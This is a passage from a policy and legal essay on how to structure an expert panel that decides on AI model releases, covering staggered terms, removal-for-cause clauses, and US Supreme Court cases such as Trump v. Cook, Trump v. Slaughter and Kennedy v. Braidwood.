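*Judicial independence and impartiality* (Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy, 2023) found that judges on non-renewable terms also wrote more separate opinions. More of these opinions criticized the state that had appointed the judge, and fewer defended it. The judges were also more likely to describe violations as systemic problems and to tell their governments how to fix them. The reform also lengthened the terms, so some of the effect may come from the extra years. And a judge who writes a critical opinion isn't necessarily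 voting differently. Still, the votes and the opinions moved in the same direction, which is better evidence than most tenure rules have.

A panel that wants to keep renewable terms could try keeping individual votes secret, so that the government can't punish members for how they voted. Scholars of international courts call this problem the "judicial trilemma": a court can fully achieve at most two of independence, accountability through reappointment, and transparency about individual votes. Judges with renewable terms and public votes are exposed to pressure, and a court can protect them by making votes secret or by ending reappointment. The European Court of Human Rights ended reappointment and still publishes its judges' dissents.

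Judges at the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg, by contrast, serve renewable six-year terms, deliberate in secret and issue one judgment without dissents. *Shaping the Bench*, which examines every potential reappointment to that court, found that governments still dropped judges on ideological grounds, so the secrecy didn't fully protect them. The World Trade Organization's appeals body also keeps secret who wrote which part of a decision, but in 2016 the United States blocked a second term for one of its members, Seung Wha Chang, and complained about decisions he had issued jointly with colleagues.

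Secrecy would be weaker still on a release panel. A nine-to-zero refusal reveals every vote, and nine people who question a developer in the same room will reveal a lot about how they are leaning. Secret votes also have a drawback, because a developer whose release is refused and a public affected by an approved release would both want to know who found the test results convincing and why.

*Shaping the Bench* nevertheless makes a case for renewable terms, disputing the usual belief that they weaken independence. Most of the judges who could be reappointed were, because governments also cared about influence, and a judge whom colleagues have elected to an important position can do more for a government than an unknown replacement. The governments were in effect relying on the judges' opinion of one another. A single term does lose good people, which would hurt a panel of AI specialists because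 there are few of them and a newcomer needs time to learn the work. But a Luxembourg judge decides a great many cases, and her government may care about only a few of them. A panel member may face one vote that matters more to a president than all her others together, and her reputation among colleagues would be little help if the president disliked how she voted.

The trilemma may also overstate what a panel loses by giving up reappointment. Whoever decides on reappointment judges members one at a time. The panel as a whole can still be held to account in ways that don't depend on members wanting a second term, such as published reasons and court review.

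A single-term rule needs careful drafting for members who join partway through a term. Fed governors can't be reappointed after a full term, but they can be after serving only the remainder of someone else's. Cook first took a seat with less than two years left and needed a second appointment in 2023 to stay, so until then she was in much the same position as a judge on a renewable term. Alan Greenspan, who also started with a partial term, served for more than 18 years.

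Giving every replacement member a full term from the day she arrives gradually destroys the staggering. If three members resign in the same month and their successors all start nine-year terms, those three seats will open together nine years later. A better rule would keep each seat's fixed expiry date and, when less than two or three years remain on a term, appoint the replacement to both the remainder and the following full term. She would serve up to 12 years without having to seek reappointment.

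### Keeping the panel's knowledge current

The main objection to long terms is that AI changes too quickly. An expert who began a nine-year term in December 2017 would be finishing it now. When she started, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was six months old, and OpenAI had not yet published its first GPT model. If she had been chosen for her knowledge of image classifiers, she might have had little to offer on whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen.

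A panel member would keep learning over nine years. She would see test results for unreleased models, which most academics never do, and some of the skills she needs stay useful for years, such as recognizing when a test is too easy or a developer is avoiding a question. But her hands-on experience of training and attacking current models would go out of date, and years since appointment is a rough but reasonable measure of how much. If terms are evenly staggered and every member serves a full term of T years, the average member was appointed T/2 years ago.

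For any panel with an odd number of seats, the average wait for a majority is also T/2. If terms are evenly staggered and members serve them in full, each extra year of protection adds a year to the average time since members were appointed. The table shows this for nine seats, and its last column uses the early-departure formula with h = 0.1.

| Term | A seat opens every | Wait for five seats | Average time since appointment | Seats refilled in four years |
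|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4 months | 1.3 to 1.7 years | 1.5 years | all 9 |
| 6 years | 8 months | 2.7 to 3.3 years | 3 years | 7.0 |
| 9 years | 12 months | 4 to 5 years | 4.5 years | 5.6 |
| 12 years | 16 months | 5.3 to 6.7 years | 6 years | 5.0 |

A single six-year term looks like a sensible compromise. It doesn't outlast a presidency, but a hostile president would still have to wait for most of one, roughly twice as long as with three-year terms. Three members at any time would have joined within the past two years. Lengthening terms from nine years to 12 saves only about 0.6 of a seat per presidency once early departures are included, and it makes members' experience more dated.

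A supermajority voting rule can make up for some of the protection lost with shorter terms. If approving open weights takes seven of nine votes, a president who wants a dangerous model published needs seven allies, and with six-year terms he waits 4 to 4.7 years to appoint them. This protects against a release that nobody can undo. The rule also makes obstruction easier, because a president who wants to block a company's release needs only three members, and he could appoint them within 1.3 to 2 years. This is probably a good trade for a model near the dangerous range, though it depends on how much harm wrongful refusals do.

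Making a panel larger does little to delay a hostile president's majority. With nine-year terms, the wait averages 4.5 years on both a nine-member panel (4 to 5 years) and a 15-member one (4.2 to 4.8 years). The larger panel does get a new member about every seven months, and it has room for both a biologist and someone who recently worked testing the security of power-company networks. But it also needs more specialists from a small pool, and more people would have to see a developer's confidential results.

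The panel could get up-to-date technical knowledge from non-voting advisers. They might come directly from a laboratory or security firm, serve for 18 months or two years, and then return. The advisers would run the tests and explain them, and panel members with long terms would decide how much risk to accept. This division works fairly well because the knowledge that goes out of date fastest is mostly about testing, while politicians and developers most want to influence the judgment about risk.

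The advisers could end up making the decision. A member who can't check a test herself has to trust the person who ran it, and an adviser who expects to return to a developer in a year has the same reasons to please it as a member near the end of her term. If the president picks the advisers, he can also change what the panel hears without replacing any members. It would be safer for the panel to hire its own advisers and publish their reports alongside its votes. In close cases, it could ask two advisers to analyse the same results separately, so that members would at least know when the experts disagree.

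## What counts as cause for removal, and who decides

The calculations for staggered terms hold only if nobody can end a term early. In US law, a fixed term of six years doesn't by itself prevent early removal. Where Congress hasn't addressed removal, whoever has the power to appoint an officer can also remove them. The Supreme Court set out this rule in *Ex parte Hennen* (1839), when it let a federal judge in Louisiana replace his court clerk with a friend, even though the judge conceded that the clerk had done his work well. The majority in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) described an end date alone as a ceiling on an officer's time in office, "not a floor", and hundreds of federal officers serve on such terms.

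### The parts of a removal clause

A removal clause has to specify the grounds for dismissing a member, who brings the charge, who decides it, what notice and hearing the member gets, whether a court can review the decision, and whether the member keeps her seat while the case is pending. The grounds get most of the attention, but strict grounds offer little protection if the same official brings the charge and decides it, and no court can review the decision.

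A common US formula allows removal for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Malfeasance is wrongdoing in the job, and neglect is failing to do it. Inefficiency is the loosest of these grounds, because a developer in a hurry could see a panel member as inefficient for requesting another month of testing. A statute also needs to say that the listed grounds are the only ones. In *Shurtleff v. United States* (1903), the Supreme Court upheld the removal of a customs appraiser for no stated reason, although his statute listed these same grounds. The Court reasoned that Congress hadn't clearly ruled out others. The Tax Court's statute does rule them out, with the words "but for no other cause".

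If a removal rule says only "for cause", judges must decide what counts. A code of conduct, such as the one Meta's Oversight Board relies on, can be far more precise. It can, for example, forbid members to trade a developer's shares or pass on its test results. But whoever can amend the code can create new grounds for dismissal, and a catch-all offence such as "bringing the panel into disrepute" gives the accuser almost as much freedom as at-will removal.

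A ban on removing members for the content of their advice forbids one reason and leaves all the others available. An official who dislikes a member's advice will name another reason, and the member then has to prove the real one. US law on public employees eases this burden a little. Once an employee shows that protected speech was a substantial factor in her dismissal, the employer must show that it would have dismissed her anyway. A panel's statute could include the same rule.

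Different people can bring the case for removal and decide it. Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent in *Cook* lists several examples while arguing a different point. An agency can dismiss one of its administrative law judges only if a separate board finds good cause after a hearing. A small board hears complaints from employees of Congress's auditor, and only a majority of that board can remove one of its members. Congress can remove the head of the auditing office by joint resolution, for one of five listed causes.

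Letting members of a release panel decide whether to remove a colleague would be risky, because a five-to-four majority could expel its opponents one by one. A safer design might have three retired judges find the facts, with the appointing authority able to dismiss a member only if the judges found the charge proved. President Taft set a loose precedent when he convened a committee of inquiry to assess whether he had cause to fire two customs appraisers. But Taft did this by choice, and how far Congress could force a president to do it is a constitutional question.

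### Trump v. Cook

The Federal Reserve Act allows the president to remove a governor "for cause" but doesn't define cause or set a procedure for removal. This didn't matter much for 111 years, because no president had tried to fire a governor.

On August 20, 2025, William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, posted a letter accusing Lisa Cook of mortgage fraud. In June 2021, before she joined the Fed, Cook took out a $203,000 mortgage on a property in Michigan and indicated that it would be her principal residence for at least a year. Fourteen days later, according to Thomas's account, she made the same commitment for a $540,000 mortgage on a property in Georgia. Lenders often charge less interest on a principal residence. Less than half an hour after Pulte's post, Trump wrote that Cook "must resign, now!!!" On August 25 he sent her a letter removing her immediately.

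Cook sued, and on September 9 a district judge ordered the Fed to let her stay while the case went on. The judge thought "cause" covered only conduct in office, and that Cook had been entitled to a hearing. The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend the order, and on June 29, 2026, the Court refused, five to four.

The government argued that cause covered any concern about a governor's "conduct, ability, fitness, or competence", except a policy disagreement, and that no court could review the president's finding. Cook argued that it covered only inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance and ineligibility for the post, which would rule out private conduct from before she took office. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, thought the government's definition too lenient, because the old cases behind the dictionary definition the government relied on required a cause to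 be substantial and reasonable. He thought Cook's too strict, because Congress had written "cause" in general terms and had not referred to the lists in other statutes.

Roberts didn't fully define "cause". He set a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. A court should ask whether the charge implies unfitness for the post or is a way to get a "more congenial" replacement. Otherwise, he reasoned, any past misstep could become a pretext for removal, and governors would know that when they voted. The same reasoning applies to a panel member voting on open weights, but the threshold may not, because Roberts tied it to the Fed's "unique historical status and role". A judge reading "for cause" in a release panel's statute could set a lower one.

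The Court decided the case on procedure. Under its decisions from 1901 and 1903, an officer with a fixed term and protection from removal must get notice and a chance to respond before dismissal. The president owed Cook an explanation of the evidence, a way to answer it and a deadline. A social media post met none of these requirements. But the hearing can be entirely in writing, and the president, who has already called for her resignation, can be the one who reads her reply. The hearing is useful mainly because it takes time and produces a record for a court to examine. The Court described that review as deferential, though judges needn't be naive about motives.

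Thomas rejected nearly every step. He thought alleged mortgage fraud was plainly cause, found no hearing requirement in the text, and considered the protection unconstitutional. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, objected that the majority had settled difficult questions on a thin record, which didn't include the mortgage applications. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with that objection and added that the district judge's order barred Cook's removal on the grounds in Trump's letter, which seemed to forbid firing her for mortgage fraud at all, even after a proper hearing. The majority read the order as blocking only that letter, and left the president free to try again.

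He did so within six weeks. On August 5 the White House told Cook that Trump was considering removing her and gave her 21 days to respond, according to Central Banking's *Trump renews push to sack Fed governor Lisa Cook*. NPR's *Trump renews push to fire Fed Governor Lisa Cook* quotes the new letter's fallback argument that, even if her conduct was no felony, it appeared to show "gross negligence" in financial transactions. Negligence is easier to prove than fraud, but it is less serious, so it may be less likely to count as cause.

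Cook's lawyer denied that she had committed mortgage fraud or "any intentional wrongdoing" (CBS News, *Fed's Lisa Cook pushes back on Trump firing threat*). In late August, Cook said there was no legal basis for removing her (ABC News, *Fed governor Lisa Cook slams Trump's renewed threat to fire her*, 2026). The government's appeal against the original order was still pending that month (Fortune, 2026). The Supreme Court had left open what happened with the mortgages and whether it amounted to cause.

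### Keeping the seat during the lawsuit

The government also argued that even an unlawfully dismissed governor should leave at once and perhaps collect back pay later. The best-known American removal case shows how little that remedy can do. Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission in October 1933 over policy differences. Humphrey died the following February, and the Supreme Court did not rule the dismissal unlawful until May 1935. Roosevelt had the commission he wanted throughout, and Humphrey's executor got four months' salary.

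Back pay would be nearly useless as a remedy for removal from a release panel. Paying a removed member can't undo the release of model weights, and her salary is trivial compared with what the release is worth to the developer. A court order that keeps her in her seat preserves her vote. Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook got such an order 15 days after her dismissal letter and voted at an interest-rate meeting a week later. The Supreme Court's decision came 308 days after the letter.

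The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) compares Cook's case with several from the same period, in which some officials fared worse. The Supreme Court kept Rebecca Slaughter off the Federal Trade Commission while she sued, and did the same to members of two boards that handle employment disputes. In the board members' case, it reasoned that letting a removed officer keep exercising executive power harms the government more than a wrongful dismissal harms the officer. It also wanted to avoid repeated removals and reinstatements. The Court did let the Register of Copyrights stay. An officer who wants an interim order keeping her in office must show, among other things, that she will probably win, so she can lose her seat under a vague removal clause long before any court interprets it.

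Even 15 days could be too long if the vote is next week. Congress could delay a dismissal until a court has reviewed it, but then a member who had taken a bribe would keep voting and reading confidential test results during the review. A compromise would be to suspend the accused member, leave the seat empty, and still require five votes out of nine to approve open weights. If the panel had been against a release by five to four, suspending one opponent would produce a four-to-four split, and the weights would stay private.

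The same rule would let an official block a release by suspending a panel member who supports it. That is a drawback, but the panel can vote again when she returns.

### David Nutt and speech as a ground for dismissal

The allegations against Cook did not formally concern her opinions. In 2009, by contrast, a British minister dismissed a scientific adviser explicitly for what he had said.

David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which ministers must consult before changing a drug's legal classification. In 2008 the council advised leaving cannabis in the least serious class, but the government moved it up anyway. In October 2009 a research centre at King's College London published a paper based on a lecture Nutt gave that July. In it he ranked alcohol and tobacco as more harmful than cannabis, LSD and ecstasy, and criticized the decision on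 cannabis. On October 30 the home secretary, Alan Johnson, asked him to resign, writing that he had lost confidence in Nutt's ability to advise him.

Johnson defended the dismissal on the grounds that nobody can be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy. His argument has some merit, because ministers answer to voters for drug law, and when the chair of an official council attacks a settled decision, people may assume that the chair speaks for the council. But Nutt had leaked nothing, and ranking harms was the job the government had appointed him to do. Five other members resigned within two weeks, and those who stayed could see that they might be dismissed for an unwelcome conclusion.

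In March 2010 the government adopted principles for scientific advice. They allow advisers to publish their research, speak to the media, and explain their advice in public even when it conflicts with policy, provided they respect confidentiality and make clear in what capacity they are speaking. An earlier draft said ministers and advisers should work towards a "shared position", but the government dropped this after scientists objected. It kept a line saying that neither side should undermine "mutual trust".

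The principles might not have prevented Nutt's dismissal. They are guidance, with no rule about dismissal and no tribunal, and Johnson could have argued that the lecture undermined trust. A ban on removal "for the content of advice" might not have helped either, because a university lecture is not advice to a minister. A release panel's clause on removal would need to cover public statements that members make in their own names, and to state separately what they must keep confidential.

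### Three invented cases

Suppose one reviewer gives a journalist the panel's draft report on a model. Another says in an interview that a developer hides its failed safety tests. Three days before a close vote on open weights, an official accuses a third reviewer of understating her income on a tax return six years ago, before she joined the panel. The table shows roughly whether each could be dismissed if the panel's statute contained only the formula on the left.

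| Formula | Leaked draft | Public criticism | Old tax offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | Yes, if confidentiality is part of her job | Probably not | Probably not |
| "For cause", as the Court read it in *Cook* | Yes, if the leak was serious | Unlikely, unless she had prejudged a pending application | Unclear |
| Breach of a code of conduct | Yes, if the code covers leaks | Depends on the wording | Only if the code reaches back before her appointment |
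| No removal for the content of advice | Yes | No, if the ban covers public statements | Yes, unless she can prove the real motive |

Every formula allows dismissal for the leak in at least some circumstances, but the case is harder than it looks. Leaking a draft that contains instructions for getting a model to help make a pathogen is much more serious than leaking one that reveals only how members are leaning. The reviewer might also have leaked the draft because an official had ordered the staff to delete a finding. A good clause would protect her if she took that complaint to an inspector general or a court, but perhaps not if she took it to a newspaper. It may also be unclear who leaked the draft. Nine members and their staff had it, so without a hearing the appointing authority can blame the member it likes least.

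Whether a panel member should be removed for publicly criticizing a developer depends mostly on timing. If the developer has an application before the panel, it can fairly doubt that she will listen to its evidence, but recusing her from that case would be enough. If nothing is pending and her claim is accurate, she has told the public something useful about a company the panel will have to judge. She would violate a code that forbids "damaging confidence in the industry" in both situations, which is a good reason to keep developers out of the drafting.

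The tax case resembles Cook's, but the link to the job is weaker. Cook helps regulate banks, so an allegation about a mortgage bears on her work, while an old tax return has little to do with reading test results. A court might still think that dishonesty matters in anyone who handles secrets worth billions. If the panel member had lied about the tax return on a disclosure form when she was appointed, the case against her would be much stronger.

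Procedure would probably help this reviewer more than any definition of cause. If she gets 21 days to respond, as Cook did, the panel will vote before anyone can dismiss her. But an official who knows this will make the accusation a month earlier or press the chair to postpone the vote. The clause could therefore say that once a developer has applied, no charge against a member takes effect until the panel has voted. It would exempt charges that concern the application, such as taking a bribe from the developer. Under this rule, a member who had cheated on her taxes would occasionally get to vote, but a president would gain nothing by holding back an old tax return until just before a vote.

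## How far US law allows panel members to be protected from the president

Even if Congress wrote all of these safeguards into a statute, the president might be legally free to ignore them. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will, although Congress had given them for-cause protection in 1914. The same reasoning almost certainly applies to a release panel that can forbid an AI release. It may not apply to a panel that only investigates and publishes, and it doesn't apply to state governments or private companies.

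### From Myers to Seila Law

The Constitution mentions only impeachment by Congress as a way for executive officials to lose office. The opinions in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) review a century of attempts to work out what else it allows. *Myers v. United States* (1926) arose because President Woodrow Wilson had fired the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that an 1876 law required. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, held the law invalid. He reasoned that a president has to carry out the laws through other people and must be able to remove those he can no longer take responsibility for.

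In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Court made a large exception, ruling unanimously that Congress could protect FTC commissioners because the commission exercised "no part of the executive power". The Court considered the commission's work "quasi-legislative" (filling in the details of general laws) and "quasi-judicial" (deciding cases). *Wiener v. United States* (1958) extended the exception to a commission that settled the claims of American prisoners of war and civilian internees after the Second World War. That commission's statute had no removal clause, but the Court inferred protection from the judicial nature of its work.

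Later cases weakened this reasoning and then narrowed the exception. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) the Court upheld protection for an independent prosecutor who investigated senior officials, but it stopped relying on the "quasi" labels and asked whether the protection kept the president from doing his job. In *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) it rejected double protection, under which the president could not freely remove the members of an accounting board or the commissioners above them. In *Seila Law* (2020) it rejected protection for a single director who ran a whole agency. By then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court recognized exceptions only for expert commissions without substantial executive power and for inferior officers with limited duties and no role in making policy.

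### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not allege neglect or wrongdoing. Slaughter sued and lost by six votes to three.

Chief Justice John Roberts began with Article II of the Constitution, which vests "the executive Power" in one president. The president can't carry out the laws alone, so Congress gives him officers, who exercise his power, not their own. If he couldn't remove them, they could use that power against his wishes, and the country would have something like the executive council that the framers rejected.

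Roberts found confirmation of the president's removal power in 1789, when the First Congress created the first departments. Under a draft bill, the secretary of foreign affairs was "to be removable by the President". The House deleted those words because they might suggest that Congress was granting the power, and passed a version worded as if the president already had it. Roberts concluded that Congress cannot limit this power, just as it cannot limit the power to pardon.

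Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, read the same debate differently. She wrote that the House was arguing about whether the Senate had to consent to a removal, and that no version of the bill dealt with whether Congress could restrict the grounds for one. She also noted that Parliament had often limited the Crown's power to remove officials. In 1790, she added, George Washington signed a law that put the chief justice and the vice president on a five-member commission managing the national debt, though he could fire neither from his main job. Roberts answered that Washington could have taken them off the commission, but Sotomayor found no evidence that any president ever did. She also pointed out that since 1887 Congress and more than a dozen presidents had created dozens of agencies with for-cause protection.

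The 1789 debate seems compatible with both readings, and historians will keep arguing about it, but anyone drafting a statute now has to work with Roberts's reading.

Under this principle, Roberts thought the FTC was "not a close case", because it has three powers the Court classed as executive. It makes rules with the force of law, for example on how websites must get parents' consent before collecting children's data. It investigates companies and enforces the law against them in its own hearings. It also sues in federal court, where it obtained a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in 2025. The Court then overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, which it considered badly reasoned, inconsistent with later cases and hard to apply. Sotomayor objected that Congress had relied on the precedent for 90 years when deciding how much power to give these agencies. Roberts replied that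 no branch can acquire another's power by using it for a long time.

### The accountability argument

The two sides also disagree about who should answer for a bad decision. Roberts argued that voters can control the executive only if they know whom to blame. When several commissioners share a power, each can blame the others, and the president can disclaim responsibility for all of them. Roberts also argued that protection doesn't take politics out of an agency, since members whom the president can't remove tend to become more dependent on Congress. Justice Neil Gorsuch added that the ideal of neutral experts had failed early. William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, was a former congressman with ties to a lumber industry that the FTC had investigated. Gorsuch also pointed out that even real experts have to trade one value against another when they make policy.

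Sotomayor agreed that accountability matters, but she didn't think it outranks every other value. She argued that officials who can be fired for any reason will tend to please whoever can fire them, and that the public then loses impartial decisions and continuity between administrations. Presidents also had considerable influence without at-will removal, because they chose the chair, shaped the budget and could dismiss a commissioner for misconduct. The FTC's priorities shifted from one administration to the next. She admitted that neither side knows whether fuller presidential control will make government more responsive or more oppressive. She saw that uncertainty as a reason to leave the choice to Congress and the president, whom voters can punish for choosing badly.

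Roberts's argument works fairly well when a release panel refuses a model. If businesses want the model, a president who could have replaced the members has to defend the decision, and voters can elect someone who will allow the release. The argument works less well for open weights, because an election can't recall them and voters can't see confidential test results. A panel whose members the president can fire at will is also weak, and he can avoid blame for a release by saying that the experts approved it. Roberts quotes a similar warning from Charles Pinckney, a delegate to the Constitutional Convention, who opposed giving the president a council: "a weak one and he will shelter himself under their sanction".

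Sotomayor's reply is weaker for the non-technical part of the decision, because impartiality is a poor reason to let specialists decide how much risk everyone else should accept.

### What the Court left open

Roberts didn't fully define executive power. He left several questions for later cases in Part III-B of his opinion, which every justice in the majority except Clarence Thomas joined.

One question concerns the Federal Reserve. The Court answered it the same day in *Trump v. Cook*, upholding the governors' for-cause protection. The majority places the Fed in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which influenced monetary policy in the early republic without full presidential control, and AI licensing has no comparable precedent. Sotomayor asked why the principle should apply only to monetary policy. A release panel's lawyers would have to ask the same question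 of a Court that has shown little interest in it.

Roberts also left open whether the president can freely remove judges of the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims, who lack the life tenure that Article III of the Constitution gives other federal judges. Congress might try to use this opening by having an ordinary agency license or refuse each release and nine protected experts hear appeals. This is speculative, because the Supreme Court also treats hearings inside an agency as an exercise of executive power, and it hasn't explained what makes the Tax Court different. Unless the law also let outsiders appeal, such a panel would catch few wrongful approvals, because a developer has no reason to appeal one.

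Roberts's most useful remark for a release panel is that some offices carry no executive power. He contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress to legislate. The Supreme Court also accepts that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist it with its own functions. It is unclear how far this goes. Sotomayor lists the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the agencies that the ruling may transform.

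Whether Congress can protect inferior officers from removal is also unsettled. A principal officer is nominated by the president, confirmed by the Senate and answers directly to the president. An inferior officer has a supervisor below the president, and Congress may let a department head appoint her. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886) the Court allowed Congress to protect inferior officers appointed by department heads, and *Slaughter* doesn't overrule that. But Roberts relied on James Madison's "chain of dependence", which runs from the lowest officers up to the president, and the government acknowledged at oral argument that its logic extends to inferior officers. The Congressional Research Service also asks whether the president could now fire such an officer directly, without going through the official who appointed her.

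### Kennedy v. Braidwood

A year before *Slaughter*, the Court held that Congress can't protect an inferior officer simply by calling her independent. The case concerned a panel that closely resembles a release panel.

The US Preventive Services Task Force has 16 unpaid members, doctors and researchers who serve staggered four-year terms. They study the evidence for services such as cancer screenings and give each service a grade. The grades were only advice until 2010, when the Affordable Care Act required most health insurers to cover any service graded A or B at no charge to the patient. By 2025, more than 40 services qualified. Congress also required the members and their advice to be "independent" and, as far as practicable, free from political pressure.

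Braidwood Management, a health and wellness business with about 70 employees, didn't want to cover some of these services. It argued that task force members had no superior and were therefore principal officers, whom the health secretary could not lawfully appoint. A trial judge and an appeals court agreed. The appeals court thought that members couldn't be free from political pressure while a politician supervised them. Under both Biden and Trump, the government had to argue that the task force was less independent than it sounded in order to save the appointments.

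In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025), six Supreme Court justices accepted this argument, including all three who later dissented in *Slaughter*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that the secretary can dismiss the members at will because he appoints them, the power to appoint normally includes the power to remove, and no statute restricts it here. The secretary can also block a recommendation before it binds anyone, because the law gives insurers at least a year to comply. Kavanaugh explained that during that time the secretary can ask the task force to withdraw a recommendation, replace the members who refuse, and then ask the new ones.

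Kavanaugh wrote that Congress must use "very clear and explicit language" to rule out at-will removal, and that the word "independent" is not enough. He thought the word mainly meant that members shouldn't let their universities, hospitals or professional associations influence them unduly. In *Wiener*, the Court had inferred protection from the nature of the job when the statute didn't mention it, but a release panel's founders can't count on courts to do that today.

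A waiting period between a panel's approval and the publication of the weights gives a court time to review the decision, but under the ruling it also gives an official time to replace the panel. With open weights the harm is limited, because a new majority that took over during the wait could only stop the release, though stopping it could still be a way to punish a company.

The task force has done little since the ruling. The health department canceled a meeting in July 2025, and a government shutdown prevented the next one in November. The task force typically meets three times a year, but by September 2026 it had last met a year earlier, according to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members to key health* (2026). Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had also removed two of its leaders. Reuters identifies them as the chair and vice chair, but *Kennedy appoints 8 new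 US Preventive Services Task Force members* (Gleeson, 2026) describes them as two vice chairs, dismissed nearly four months before he made new appointments. On September 17 he named eight new members, enough to fill half the seats.

None of this required a mass dismissal like the one at the vaccine committee. With 16 seats and four-year terms, about four seats open each year, so a secretary who fills none for two years can then fill eight at once. Expired terms could account for most of the vacancies. It is too early to know whether the new members will grade services differently. The eight existing members know that the secretary can dismiss them too.

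### Three versions of the nine-seat panel

The Court hasn't ruled on any body that reviews AI releases, so the conclusions below are inferences from *Slaughter* and *Braidwood*, and some are much more certain than others.

If the panel can forbid a release, the president can almost certainly dismiss its members at will. The Supreme Court considers an agency executive whenever it enforces a law against private parties, as the panel would by refusing a developer's application. Justice Sotomayor expects the ruling to apply to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose licensing of reactors is the closest existing parallel. Courts would probably also strike down required notice, a hearing, or a rule that no charge against a member takes effect until after the panel's vote, since a president who has to wait for the vote can't remove anyone at will.

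Congress might enact for-cause protection anyway, but the Court could strike down the protection and leave the rest of the statute in force, as it did in 2010 and 2020. The president would then gain control of a release panel that kept its power over every developer. Gorsuch warned that such a mistake is hard to undo, because a president can veto any bill that takes the power back. The statute could include a fallback, such as requiring seven votes instead of five to approve open weights if a court strikes down the members' protection.

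A panel that only investigates models and publishes its findings has a better chance of keeping for-cause protection, though this inference is much less certain. Its case would be strongest if it reported to Congress and had no power to punish anyone. Later legislation could weaken that case. The task force's members were not officers until Congress made insurers follow their grades. Similarly, if a later law barred developers from publishing any model that the panel rated dangerous, the panel would be exercising power over private parties even if its own statute had not changed.

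If a department head, such as the commerce secretary, appoints the panel and the statute has no removal clause, *Braidwood* fairly clearly allows the secretary to dismiss the members at will. An explicit for-cause clause might survive under *Perkins*. But the surviving exception, as the Court described it before *Slaughter*, covers officers who don't make policy, and deciding how much danger is acceptable in a publicly released model closely resembles making policy.

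Members protected by the clause would also need a superior who supervises their work, or they would no longer be inferior officers. The Court allowed for-cause protection for patent judges in 2021 only after making sure that the director of the patent office could review their decisions. A protected panel under the commerce secretary would probably need the same arrangement, so the secretary could overrule the nine experts without firing any of them. The protection would still have some value, because the secretary would have to overrule the panel openly and in his or her own name, instead of replacing the members and presenting the new decision as theirs.

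### Rules that make a dismissal less useful

Congress may be unable to stop the president from firing panel members, but it can make firing them less useful. The Congressional Research Service suggests several ways to do this and points out that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's general rules on how agencies must carry out their work.

One is a quorum, the number of members who must take part for the panel to act. A quorum alone gives limited protection. Suppose the nine members are again split four to four with one undecided, the quorum is seven, and a majority of those present decides. If a president who wants the release fires two opponents, the remaining seven members still meet the quorum and can approve the release the same day by at least four votes to three.

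As with a suspended member, counting votes against all nine seats, including vacant ones, works better. If approval takes five votes, the president in this example has four and must get at least one replacement through the Senate, unless he can win over the undecided member. If approval takes seven, he needs two replacements with that member's vote or three without it. The rule protects against a release only if the law forbids releases without the panel's approval. If developers may release a model unless the panel objects, a president can get the release he wants by firing enough members to leave the panel unable to act.

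The legal risk of such voting rules looks low. A challenger could argue that they indirectly burden the removal power, but nothing in *Slaughter*, which lets the president remove members, entitles him to a particular vote from the remaining members. The practical drawback is more serious, because a seven-vote rule already makes obstruction easier, and a president who can fire three members and nominate no replacements could block every release.

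Senate confirmation is legally the safest substitute because the Constitution provides for it. Congress can also require it for inferior officers, and Roberts accepted that the Senate may refuse the people a president would prefer. Confirmation slows a takeover more than it prevents one, and its value depends on how the panel counts votes. If the members the president hasn't fired are enough to give him the result he wants, he doesn't need the Senate to confirm replacements.

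Congress can also protect the panel's decisions instead of its members. It could require the panel to publish its test results and reasons, and to wait 60 days before an approval takes effect. If the president replaced four members and the panel then approved a model it had previously refused, it would have to explain to a court what had changed. General rules like these carry little legal risk. But they are weak against a president who appoints capable allies, because those allies will write a good explanation and judges usually defer to experts on technical questions.

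### Panels outside the executive branch

Congress could also place the panel in the legislative branch. The president can't dismiss the director of the Congressional Budget Office, for example, whom congressional leaders appoint. A panel like this could test AI models and report on them, which *Slaughter* leaves open. It couldn't forbid a release, because the Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress may not give executive power to an official whom Congress can remove. The panel would also depend on whichever party controlled Congress. In 1995 Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which then closed.

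A body can also belong less fully to the legislative branch than it appears to. Shira Perlmutter directs the US Copyright Office, which is part of the Library of Congress. In a report released on May 9, 2025, her office expressed doubt that some uses of copyrighted works to train AI were lawful. The next day the White House told her she was dismissed. By law the librarian of Congress appoints the head of the Copyright Office, but Trump had just fired the librarian and named a Justice Department official as acting replacement. Perlmutter challenged her dismissal in court.

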